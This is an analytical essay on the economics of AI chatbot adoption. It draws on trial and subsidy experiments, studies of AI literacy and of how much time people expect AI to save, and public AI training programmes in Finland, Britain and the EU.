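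Shapiro adds that a seller who could offer discounts only to new customers would find it profitable to inform more people. A software company can do this with a free trial. But AI companies, unlike a monopolist, can lose the customers they inform to competitors. Someone who learns from one company's free trial that chatbots can match invoices may subscribe to a competitor's chatbot, which gives each company less reason to offer a trial.

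### Cheap bed nets in Kenya

Many development workers worry that people who get something cheaply once will refuse to pay the full price later. In *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, Dupas (2014) tested this with the Olyset, a bed net treated with long-lasting insecticide to protect against malaria. It was more comfortable and durable than the nets people knew. Local shops sold ordinary nets for $1.50 but did not stock the Olyset.

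In 2007, 1,120 households in western Kenya received a voucher for one Olyset bed net, which they had three months to redeem. The price on the voucher varied at random from zero to $3.80, about two days' pay for casual farm work.

| Price on the voucher | Households that got the net |
|---|---|
| Free | 98% |
| $0.60 | 70% |
| $1.40 | 55% |
| Just over $1.50 | About 30% |
| $3.80 | 7% |

People who had paid more were no more likely to use their net. A year later, about 90% of the households offered a free net had one and used it, compared with fewer than 10% of those offered one for $3.80.

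At that point Dupas offered every household in four of the six areas another Olyset for $2.30. Among those whose first price had been above $0.75, 13.7% bought one. Households that had been offered the first net for $0.75 or less were 6.8 percentage points more likely to buy, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That is weak evidence of an increase, but it makes a large decrease unlikely. Most of the subsidised households already had an Olyset that would last four or five years, while most of the others had none, so even equal sales would have suggested that the subsidised group valued the net more.

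The subsidies also affected neighbours. In the first phase, a household was 22 percentage points more likely to buy a net if all the participating neighbours within 500 metres had been offered one for $0.75 or less than if none had. On average about a quarter had, so the typical effect was nearer 5 points. A year later, such households were 18 points less likely to buy, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Dupas suggests that malaria had become rarer where many people slept under nets, so their neighbours had less need for one.

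These comparisons measure two effects together. A household that got a cheap net learned what it was like, but may also have come to regard $0.75 as the proper price, which economists call anchoring. To separate the two effects, Dupas used a model in which a high opinion of the net matters more where malaria is common, while annoyance at a price rise is the same everywhere. Because the neighbours' subsidies were random, households that had faced the same two prices lived with different amounts of malaria around them. The differences in what these households bought help to distinguish learning from anchoring.

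By these estimates, a year with the net raised people's opinion of its quality by 41%, which increased demand as much as a 30% price cut. The estimated anchoring effect was close to zero. However, the split between learning and anchoring depends on Dupas's assumption that a second net is worth 85% as much as the first. If it is worth just as much, the estimated learning is much smaller. The vouchers also stated the full retail price, which may have stopped people from treating the discounted price as normal.

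### What carries over to AI

Whether a trial raises demand depends on what people expected and what they can notice before it ends. Dupas expects subsidies to work for improved cookstoves, because people tend to overestimate how hard it is to adapt their cooking, and the stove lasts long enough for them to learn otherwise. Water disinfectant is a worse candidate, because users taste the chlorine at once but finish a bottle in a month, before they can notice that their family has less diarrhoea. One free bottle made no difference to use two years later, though repeated free supplies did seem to help. Households whose friends had received free deworming pills were less likely to take the pills themselves, apparently because they had learned that the drug made children feel sick and did little for their own family.

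A chatbot is like the cookstove when users can check its work and the main obstacle is learning a new routine. When it gives fluent but wrong answers, it is the opposite of the disinfectant, because users see the benefit immediately. They may not discover the harm for months, so a trial would leave them with too high an opinion of it.

Price is a bigger difference between bed nets and chatbots. Removing the last $0.60 from the price of a bed net raised the share of households that got one from 70% to 98%. Basic chatbots are already free, but about half of American adults still don't use them. The remaining barrier is the time and effort of a first serious attempt, so a government that wanted a similar rise in adoption would have to pay people for their time or make the attempt easier.

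A randomised trial in rural Bangladesh, where few households used public clinics, compared the effects of information, easier access and encouragement to make a first visit. *Evidence on information, access frictions, and experience in public healthcare use* reports that neither information about the clinics nor making them easier to reach had a significant effect on completed visits. Encouragement raised the share of people who completed a first visit by 18 percentage points. Of the encouraged people who went, 31% used formal care again within two months, compared with 9% of those who had gone without any help from the researchers. The two groups of visitors may have differed in other ways, and the encouragement itself may have prompted some of the return visits.

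Guidance during the trial also seems to matter. *Technology Lecture 1* (Olken, 2008), a set of slides for an MIT course, summarises experiments by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson with fertiliser on Kenyan maize farms. Fertiliser could be very profitable, but only in the right amounts. Farmers who tried it on a demonstration plot, with information on how to use it, were 10 to 17 percentage points more likely to use it in later seasons. A starter kit of fertiliser without the information had about half the effect, and it faded over time. Free access to a chatbot is more like the starter kit than the demonstration plot.

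### Waiting for someone else to try it

People may also put off a trial because they can learn from someone else's. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the two-armed bandit, the model behind Rothschild's shopkeeper, to many players who can watch one another. What one player learns is a public good, so each is tempted to let the others do the experimenting.

Suppose two bookkeepers each have 20 tasks ahead, and a 30-minute test would show for certain whether a tool is good. As in the earlier example, the tool has a one-in-four chance of being good, and a good tool saves ten minutes per task, so the result is worth an average of 50 minutes to each bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who runs the test herself gains an average of 20 minutes after subtracting the time it takes, while one who learns the result from her colleague gains the full 50.

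If the two bookkeepers decide at the same time without agreeing on a plan, testing and waiting are equally good for each of them when the other has a 40% chance of testing, because waiting is then worth 0.4 × 50 = 20 minutes, the same as testing. The chance that neither tests is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. With ten bookkeepers, the same reasoning raises the chance that nobody tests to 57%, even though the result would be worth 500 minutes to the group.

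Bolton and Harris also describe an opposing effect. If a bookkeeper's test looks promising, her colleagues may run tests of their own, and she will learn from theirs. This possibility gives her a reason to start sooner.

Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, used a national survey of rural Indian households to study both kinds of learning during the Green Revolution, when farmers were deciding whether to plant new high-yielding seeds. Not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier, which shrank as farmers gained experience. Both a farmer's own experience and the neighbours' experience made the seeds more profitable, but according to Olken, the farmer's own experience had a much larger effect.

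Neighbours share the same weather and soil, so a run of good harvests could be mistaken for learning. Foster and Rosenzweig therefore checked farmers who had not planted the new seeds. If the village's experience with the seeds taught people how to grow them, it should not have affected these farmers' profits. The researchers found no effect once they followed the same farms over time.

Farmers planted less of the new seed when their neighbours owned more animals and irrigation equipment, assets that made those neighbours more likely to plant it. Foster and Rosenzweig interpret this as free-riding. *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption*, a study of hybrid rice in the Indian state of Bihar, cites a similar pattern in Mozambique. According to that study, farmers there became more likely to adopt a new crop as more of their friends and relatives did,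 up to a point, and then became less likely to.

In simulations that Olken reports, learning from neighbours delayed adoption but still raised farmers' profits, because they avoided some costly mistakes. The delay was a loss only compared with what they could have earned if each had considered how their own experience would help their neighbours. This supports subsidising the first few people to try a technology more than subsidising everybody.

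People can learn from others' trials only if they can observe them. In the Kenyan fertiliser experiments, farmers whom the researchers invited to discuss a friend's results responded almost as strongly as the friend did, though the effect faded sooner. Other neighbours did not respond, and only 46% of farmers could say what their neighbours had planted. Chatbot use is even harder to observe than a planted field, because a bookkeeper can use a chatbot for months without anyone in the next office knowing.

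Free-riding is also a poor explanation for why some people had never tried a chatbot by 2026, because anyone waiting for others to test chatbots had years of results to ask about by then. It better explains why people haven't tried new and specialised uses. If nobody in a trade has tried a tool on the trade's records, an association could pay one member to test it for half an hour and publish the results, though members with much messier records would learn less from them.

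### What a free chatbot teaches about a paid one

Shapiro's introductory offer gives a new customer the full product cheaply for a short time, whereas ChatGPT's free plan in 2026 is more limited but has no end date. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, users can send unlimited ordinary messages unless they abuse the service. OpenAI caps image creation and other tools separately, and users in some countries may see advertisements.

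OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* gives the US prices of the three paid plans on sale when the company launched Go, the cheapest of them. OpenAI's (2026) release notes of 9 September 2026 add a $100 version of Pro and show how the plans differ for spoken conversations.

| Plan | US price per month | Daily limit on spoken conversations | Voice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $8 | 3 hours | GPT-Live-1 mini |
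| Plus | $20 | 3 hours | GPT-Live-1 |
| Pro | $100 | 15 hours | GPT-Live-1 |
| Pro | $200 | Unlimited | GPT-Live-1 |

Someone on the $8 plan who finds the voice assistant not very capable has been using a smaller model than Plus subscribers get. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go* also warns that some advanced products may require Plus or another plan. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that OpenAI was bringing back five-hour usage limits on ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex for Plus subscribers, but not for Pro subscribers.

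A weaker free version can mislead people who assume it works as well as the paid one. Suppose the paid version of a tool would give the bookkeeper a useful answer 80% of the time, but the free version would do so only 40% of the time. She starts with a 25% estimate that the tool is good and doesn't know that the versions differ. The chance that her first three answers are all useless is about 22% with the free version and 0.8% with the paid one. Three useless answers would lower her estimate to 1.2%, and she would see no point in paying.

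Unlimited messages make this mistake worse. Repeated tries helped in the earlier examples because they averaged out luck, but here they make her more certain about the wrong product. If she tried ten invoices and got four useful answers, which is typical of the free version, her estimate would fall below 1%.

She avoids the mistake if she knows that the free version is weaker, but then she may learn very little from using it. If the free version would do equally badly whether or not the paid version suited her, her estimate should stay at 25% however many invoices she tries. She would need a trial of the paid version to find out whether it suits her.

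These rates are invented, and a free version may do simple jobs as well as a paid one. A weak version can also improve the opinion of someone who expected even less. The problem is most likely on long or difficult tasks, where better models outperform weaker ones and a user might gain most from paying.

A company can't easily solve this by giving everyone its best model, because then few people would pay. A time-limited trial of the better plan would show newcomers what it can do without giving it away permanently, but the trial has to last long enough. Ma and colleagues' simulated slow learner needed a few hundred uses to get past her low expectations, more than a week's trial would allow.

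### Trials that look better than the product

A trial can also make a product look better than it is, unlike the trials discussed so far, which were at worst noisy or too pessimistic. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) describes an online platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is either good or bad, and someone using a bad one eventually finds out. But some bad products are "glossy" at first, meaning that an attractive appearance or a delayed drawback temporarily hides that they are bad.

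Acemoglu and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. In the second, the platform knows, because AI tools have predicted the user's reactions from data on similar people. The user still learns from her own experience by Bayes' rule, but she doesn't realise that the platform knows more than she does, so she infers nothing from what it offers her.

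Suppose half of the products are good, and half of the bad ones but none of the good ones are glossy. A platform that left out the glossy products would raise the chance that a randomly picked product is good from 50% to 67%, while one that promoted only those products would lower it to zero.

Which policy is more profitable depends on how long the gloss lasts. Suppose users take a week on average to discover that an ordinary bad product is bad. If gloss lasts one day, they discover a glossy one after about eight days, and the platform would do better to offer something that might be good and keep selling. If gloss lasts a year, the user pays for more than a year before she finds out. Her opinion of the product improves in the meantime because she takes the absence of bad news as a good sign.

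| | Gloss fades quickly | Gloss lasts a long time |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform does with its knowledge | Guides the user towards better products | Promotes glossy products |
| The user | Gains | Loses |
| The platform's profit | Rises | Rises |

Profit rises in both cases, so a platform's growing revenue is not evidence that its recommendations help anyone. More choice makes the problem worse when gloss lasts. In the example, one product in four is glossy, so a platform with two products has at least one glossy product to promote 44% of the time, compared with 94% for a platform with ten.

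The model contains no data on how long gloss lasts for real products, and it depends on users not suspecting that the platform's recommendations favour glossy products. Users who knew this would discount the recommendations. The model applies to anything a platform sells, which could include AI tools. A tool for summarising contracts may produce summaries that read well from the first day but leave out a clause that nobody misses until there is a dispute. A free month would then win customers who are worse off for having tried the tool, and a government subsidy would add to their number.

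Some good products look bad at first, which never happens in the model. On her first two Fridays with a chatbot, the bookkeeper may finish later than usual because she has to work out how to export the bank statement and what to ask for. If the trial ends there, she has done nearly all of the extra work and seen hardly any of the benefit.

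## Public AI education and who it would persuade

If someone had shown the bookkeeper how to export the bank statement and what to ask for, she might not have lost those two Fridays. Governments now offer free courses on AI, partly so that more people will use it. This plan assumes that people avoid AI because they know little about it.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Tully, Longoni and Appel ran seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Most people seem to expect the opposite. Before these studies, the researchers asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and between 64% and 74% of each group thought so. All 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurer would have aimed new AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

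### Knowing less and wanting it more

The first study compared an index of AI skills and jobs in 27 countries with a late 2021 survey that asked the public questions such as whether AI products made their lives easier. The share of people who answered favourably was about 6 percentage points lower in countries with twice the index score, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for how developed each country was. This is weak evidence about teaching the public about AI, because the index largely counts specialists and the survey asked the general public.

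The other six studies tested individuals' knowledge of AI with either 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions. The last column of the next table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how the answers of someone who scored one standard deviation above average differed from those of someone with an average score.

| Participants | What they rated | Scale | Difference with a higher test score |
|---|---|---|---|
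| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments | 1–5 | −0.2 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI product | 1–5 | −0.2 |
| 1,006 US adults | AI or a human for five tasks, such as inventing a recipe | 1–7 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 online participants | General attitudes to AI products | 1–7 | −0.1 |
| 1,099 online workers | AI or a human for 26 tasks | 1–7 | −0.2 |
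| 1,006 consumers | AI or a human for tasks that seem to need human qualities | 1–7 | −0.4 |
| The same study | AI or a human for tasks that don't | 1–7 | +0.2 |

These differences are small. In the first five rows, knowledge of AI explains between 0.5% and 10% of the variation in people's answers.

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes them want to use it. Participants with low scores agreed more often than those with high scores that AI "seems magical", and they reported more awe. But in the study of general attitudes, they rated AI as less capable of jobs such as driving a car or writing a news article, and they were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

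The less knowledgeable participants wanted AI more even though they expected less of it, which doesn't fit the idea of a belief trap well. A course could therefore raise people's opinion of what AI can do while making them less keen to use it.

However, among the 26 tasks, which ranged from predicting how funny a joke is to predicting students' results, the link was weaker for those people considered objective. In the last study, half of the participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column, and the other half considered related tasks that don't, such as checking facts for a news outlet. In the second group, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it. Matching invoices is much more like checking facts than writing a column, so these results give no reason to think a course would make the bookkeeper less willing to use AI.

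The studies by Tully and colleagues also can't show what a course would do, because they measured people's knowledge without trying to change it. Tully and colleagues call for experiments on that question. Careless answers could also explain part of the link between knowing less about AI and being keener on it. Someone who clicks at random scores badly on a test and ends up near the middle of every other scale. If most attentive people prefer a human, or have never used an AI image generator, the careless person will look unusually keen on AI. Tully and colleagues used attention checks, which reduce this problem but don't remove it. In the study of past use, people who did badly on questions about history and biology also reported using more AI, as carelessness would predict, but the link with knowledge of AI remained after adjusting for general knowledge.

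Saying in a survey that one is willing to use AI is also different from using it. NORC's figures show far more personal use among Americans with a degree than among those without one. Education is not the same as knowledge of AI, but that gap would be surprising if knowing less about AI strongly increased actual use.

*Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers by Tully, Longoni and Appel, suggests advertising the "magic" of AI to people who know little about it and warns that education may reduce adoption. Whether lower adoption would be a loss depends on which uses people give up. The scale for undergraduates ranged from not using a chatbot at all to handing in its work unedited, so a student who relied on chatbots less after a course on AI might well be better off.

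### How much time people expect AI to save

Experiments on short tasks show that expectations of AI can be far too high. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues report three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, drawn to represent US adults. The studies used 12 kinds of task, each with an easy and a harder version, such as adding two numbers or seven, or naming one Olympic medallist or five. Each task took less than five minutes without help. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a chat box on the same page as the task.

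In the main study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take them alone and with help, which was the AI for some and another person for the rest. A sample of 1,001 people did the tasks, and the researchers randomly chose who had to use the AI. Of these 1,001 people, 307 also made predictions.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
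| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Mental effort saved, on a 7-point scale | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Participants knew roughly how long they would take alone, but they expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. The measured saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant. They spent an average of 49 seconds writing their requests and 38 seconds dealing with the replies. On the easy versions, the AI made them 10 seconds slower. If easy and hard versions were equally common, it must have saved about 25 seconds on the hard ones.

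Yu and colleagues also let 498 people choose whether to use the AI. The participants used it for 38% of the easy tasks, while a separate group had expected to use it for 20%. For example, hardly anyone in that group expected to use AI to add 27 and 56, but at least a fifth of the people given that sum did.

In the third study, some of the 592 participants had to do two tasks with the AI and others had to do them alone. Everyone then chose whether to use the AI for two easy tasks. People who had just used the AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The people who had used the AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster.

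That result qualifies the argument that optimists soon correct themselves because they use the product and see it fail. Even a user who notices wrong answers can't see how long the task would have taken her without the AI, so if she overestimates the time she saves, she may go on doing so for as long as she uses it. The result also suggests that training consisting only of practice, like the 200 to 400 compulsory uses in Ma and colleagues' simulation, is risky, because people may pick up the habit of using AI without learning when it helps. But the researchers measured the effect within a single session, so it may not last.

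This kind of over-adoption wastes little time. Someone who lost 10 seconds on each of five easy tasks a day would lose about five hours a year, while the bookkeeper loses an hour a week by not using a chatbot. Participants who had to use the AI also reported less effort, and reviewers rejected 2.3% of their answers as wrong or poor, compared with 4.7% for people working alone. A person who would rather wait 10 seconds than think is not making a mistake. But many participants said they chose the AI because it was faster, and on the easy tasks it generally wasn't.

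### Two campaigns

Suppose a town has 100 people who don't use AI. If they started, 30 would gain 10 hours a year each, 20 would lose 5 hours each, and the other 50 would be unaffected. An enthusiastic campaign persuades half of those who would gain and half of those who would lose. A more informative campaign helps people work out which group they are in, and persuades half of those who would gain and none of those who would lose.

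The enthusiastic campaign produces 15 × 10 − 10 × 5 = 100 units, and the informative one produces 15 × 10 = 150. In a second town, where only 10 people would gain and 40 would lose, the enthusiastic campaign produces 5 × 10 − 20 × 5 = −50 units, and the informative one produces 5 × 10 = 50.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| People who would gain / lose | 30 / 20 | 10 / 40 |
| Enthusiastic campaign, new users | 25 | 25 |
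| Enthusiastic campaign, total gain | 100 | −50 |
| Informative campaign, new users | 15 | 5 |
| Informative campaign, total gain | 150 | 50 |

(New users here leave out the 50 people to whom AI makes no difference.)

Anyone who judged the campaigns by the number of new users would prefer the enthusiastic one in both towns. In the second town, it would attract five times as many new users as the informative one but leave people worse off.

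In the second town, an informative campaign would still do some good if it persuaded only half of the people who would gain and as many as 9 of the 40 who would lose. But if attending a course took up 1 unit of everybody's time, each town would lose 100 units. The enthusiastic campaign would then only break even in the first town, and even the informative one would leave the second town 50 units worse off.

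Nobody knows which town is more like a real country. The numbers also depend on people acting on what they learn, which the Danish workers mostly didn't do. And the same person may need correcting in both directions. Participants in the experiments on short tasks overestimated how well AI adds two numbers, and some of them may underestimate how well it would do a long job they have never thought of giving it.

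### Free courses in Finland and Britain

One of the best-known public AI courses, Elements of AI, appeared in 2018. The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor developed it, and Finland later offered it to the whole European Union. Aschemann's *Open Online Course Elements of AI* describes six chapters, which cover what AI is, how it solves problems, real applications, machine learning, neural networks and the effects of AI on society. The course requires no advanced mathematics or programming and takes 30 to 60 hours. More than 2 million people in over 170 countries have registered, about 40% of them women and a quarter of them over 45.

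Far fewer people finish the course than enroll. The Nomad Today gives an earlier count of 244,902 people enrolled across the EU. About 39,000 of them (15.9%) completed the course. The aim was to train 1% of EU citizens, or about 4.5 million people. Finland did much better, with about 2% of its population completing it. That would be over 100,000 people, so the EU count probably leaves out many Finns. Finland's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment provided the initial funding, and the European Commission translated the course into the EU's official languages, according to the Finnish government's *Elements of AI course continues to increase artificial intelligence skills among Europeans*.

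The course aims to demystify AI, which Tully and colleagues suspect would make the technology less appealing. That isn't a flaw in a course meant to inform citizens, but the course is a slow way to get the bookkeeper to use a chatbot. If the chatbot saves her an hour a week, she will need 30 to 60 weeks to recover the time she spent on the course, and a chapter on neural networks won't help her decide which invoices to check.

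British courses are much shorter and more practical. The UK government's AI Skills Boost programme offers free online training to every adult. Some courses take less than 20 minutes, and they teach people to use AI for tasks such as drafting text and doing paperwork. Learners who complete approved courses receive a virtual badge. The target is to train 10 million workers by 2030, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized businesses, according to Enterprise Nation, a support network for small firms.

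The government reported that the programme had delivered one million courses since June, when the expansion to all adults was new. PwC UK, which runs the programme's website, reports that just over 2,000 people registered there and started learning in its first seven months. One person can take several courses, but people must still have taken nearly all of the million elsewhere, presumably with the participating technology companies.

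Britain has since spent more on the same goal. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reports a £200 million fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026) announced over £800,000 for four training projects in the town of Barnsley. In December, the government also partnered with 17 technology and finance firms to offer small businesses free training and discounts of up to 95% on digital and AI tools (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026).

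A 20-minute course is short enough that even a small benefit would justify taking it. But these figures all count registrations, courses or pounds. None compares people who took a course with similar people who didn't, so they can't show whether the training led anyone to use AI, or to use it well.

### A legal duty to teach employees

The European Union makes employers responsible for some of this teaching. Article 4 of its AI Act originally required developers of AI systems, and organisations that use them, to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 regulation that postponed the rules for high-risk systems also softened this duty from 27 July. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that these organisations must still take measures to support AI literacy among their employees and others acting on their behalf, but no longer have to guarantee that every individual reaches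 a certain level. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also describes the duty as mandatory but relaxed.

The duty is limited as a remedy for under-adoption because it applies only to organisations that already develop or use AI. If the bookkeeper's firm uses none, Article 4 doesn't require it to teach her anything. The duty also doesn't cover what people do at home. An employer that uses AI can comply by supporting its staff's learning, even if some of them learn very little. The softer wording spares firms the cost of testing everyone, but it also removes a reason to find out whether the teaching works.

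### Google's training pilot

A British pilot called AI Works measured what people did after their training. Google funded the pilot and, as the maker of the Gemini chatbot, had a commercial interest in the result. It worked with the research firm Public First (Google, *AI Works*, 2025). The pilot trained 475 school staff, 404 members of the trade union Community and 905 people in small and medium-sized businesses, mostly for 2.5 to 5 hours.

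The sessions covered how AI works, its limitations, how to write a request and how to check the answer, with examples from the participants' line of work. Three months later, far more of those who answered the survey were using AI every day.

| Group | Replies before | Replies three months later | Daily users before | Daily users three months later | Later share if no one who dropped out used AI daily |
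|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School staff | 506 | 104 | 19% | 47% | 10% |
| Union members | 145 | 122 | 9% | 29% | 24% |
| Small businesses | 594 | 95 | 29% | 60% | 10% |

The last column is a worst case, which assumes that everyone who answered the final survey had also answered the first. Some of the people who stopped replying surely used AI every day, but so few people in the schools and small businesses answered the final survey that the figures can't rule out a fall in daily use there. The result for union members is much more reliable, although only about a third of the members who took the training had answered the first survey, and they had all volunteered.

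There was also no untrained group for comparison. Public First's national polls found that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 28% to 34% between August 2024 and March 2025, so use was growing without the training, though more slowly than among trainees. People who sign up for AI training may also have been about to start using AI anyway. Google could have separated the effect of the training from these other explanations by randomly choosing half of the applicants to wait three months. Even with 321 final replies, a 20-point difference between the two groups would have been clear.

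Participants estimated that AI was saving them an average of 122 hours a year. This estimate deserves little weight because, in the experiments on short tasks, people expected AI to save about seven times as much time as it did, and they still overestimated the saving after using it. Timing a few typical jobs with and without AI would have been more informative.

The pilot gives better evidence of why people don't use AI. In the first national poll, 38% of the education workers who didn't use AI at work said it wasn't relevant to their job, compared with 16% who said they didn't trust it. After the training, 90% of the school staff said they were surprised by what AI could do. This is fairly direct evidence that many had underestimated it, although a well-chosen demonstration can also surprise people who won't benefit much.

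Many teachers also worried that using AI was cheating, and only 46% of union members felt they understood what their employers wanted them to do with it. These people may know how good a chatbot is and still avoid it because they think they shouldn't use it. An employer that allows AI use can correct that belief with one clear email.

Google has since started a national version, AI Works for Britain, which it describes in *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity*.

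### What structured guidance adds

A randomised experiment gives a better idea of what instruction adds beyond access to the tool. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), Anand and Idan describe 179 Texas A&M University students, mostly engineers, who spent three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except large language models. All of them were supposed to study for at least three hours a day, and they then took a 28-question exam.

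Students with ChatGPT averaged 56%, compared with 48% for those without it. The comparison is less reliable because 20 people without ChatGPT dropped out before the exam, while 9 people with it did.

Among the students who had ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start were split at random into groups. One group received a roadmap, which listed the essential topics in a suggested order of study. Another had to study for an extra hour each day.

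| Beginners with ChatGPT | Average exam score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 38% | 22 points |
| An extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |
| Roadmap | 45% | 14 points |

The extra hour made no difference, but the roadmap seemed to raise scores by 7 points, or about two questions. Anand and Idan call this difference weakly significant. If the experiment's seven groups were about the same size, each had roughly 25 students, and a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The roadmap may have had no effect. Students who were poor at writing requests and checking the answers seemed to benefit most, but that result is equally uncertain.

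The exam tested what students had learned about language models, so it doesn't show whether they later used AI more, or more sensibly. It also didn't involve people who avoid AI. Still, the pattern resembles what happened with fertiliser in Kenya, where farmers who received guidance kept using it more than those who received only a starter kit.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that the people most enthusiastic about chatbots are the ones who would benefit most from them. Students who liked studying with chatbots were somewhat better at using them, but the correlation was only 0.26. Some keen students were unskilled, and some skilled students preferred lectures or studying with friends. (It is unclear how the paper measured this skill, which it describes in one place as self-assessed and in another as inferred from behaviour.) A campaign that only made chatbots more exciting would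 attract many keen but unskilled students, the group that benefited least from ChatGPT.

For the bookkeeper, a roadmap might fit on one page. She would first test the chatbot on last month's invoices, supplier by supplier. Then she would time herself on two similar batches, one by hand and one with the chatbot, including the time she spent writing the request and checking the result. The lesson would still have worked if the chatbot was slower and she went back to doing the invoices by hand.
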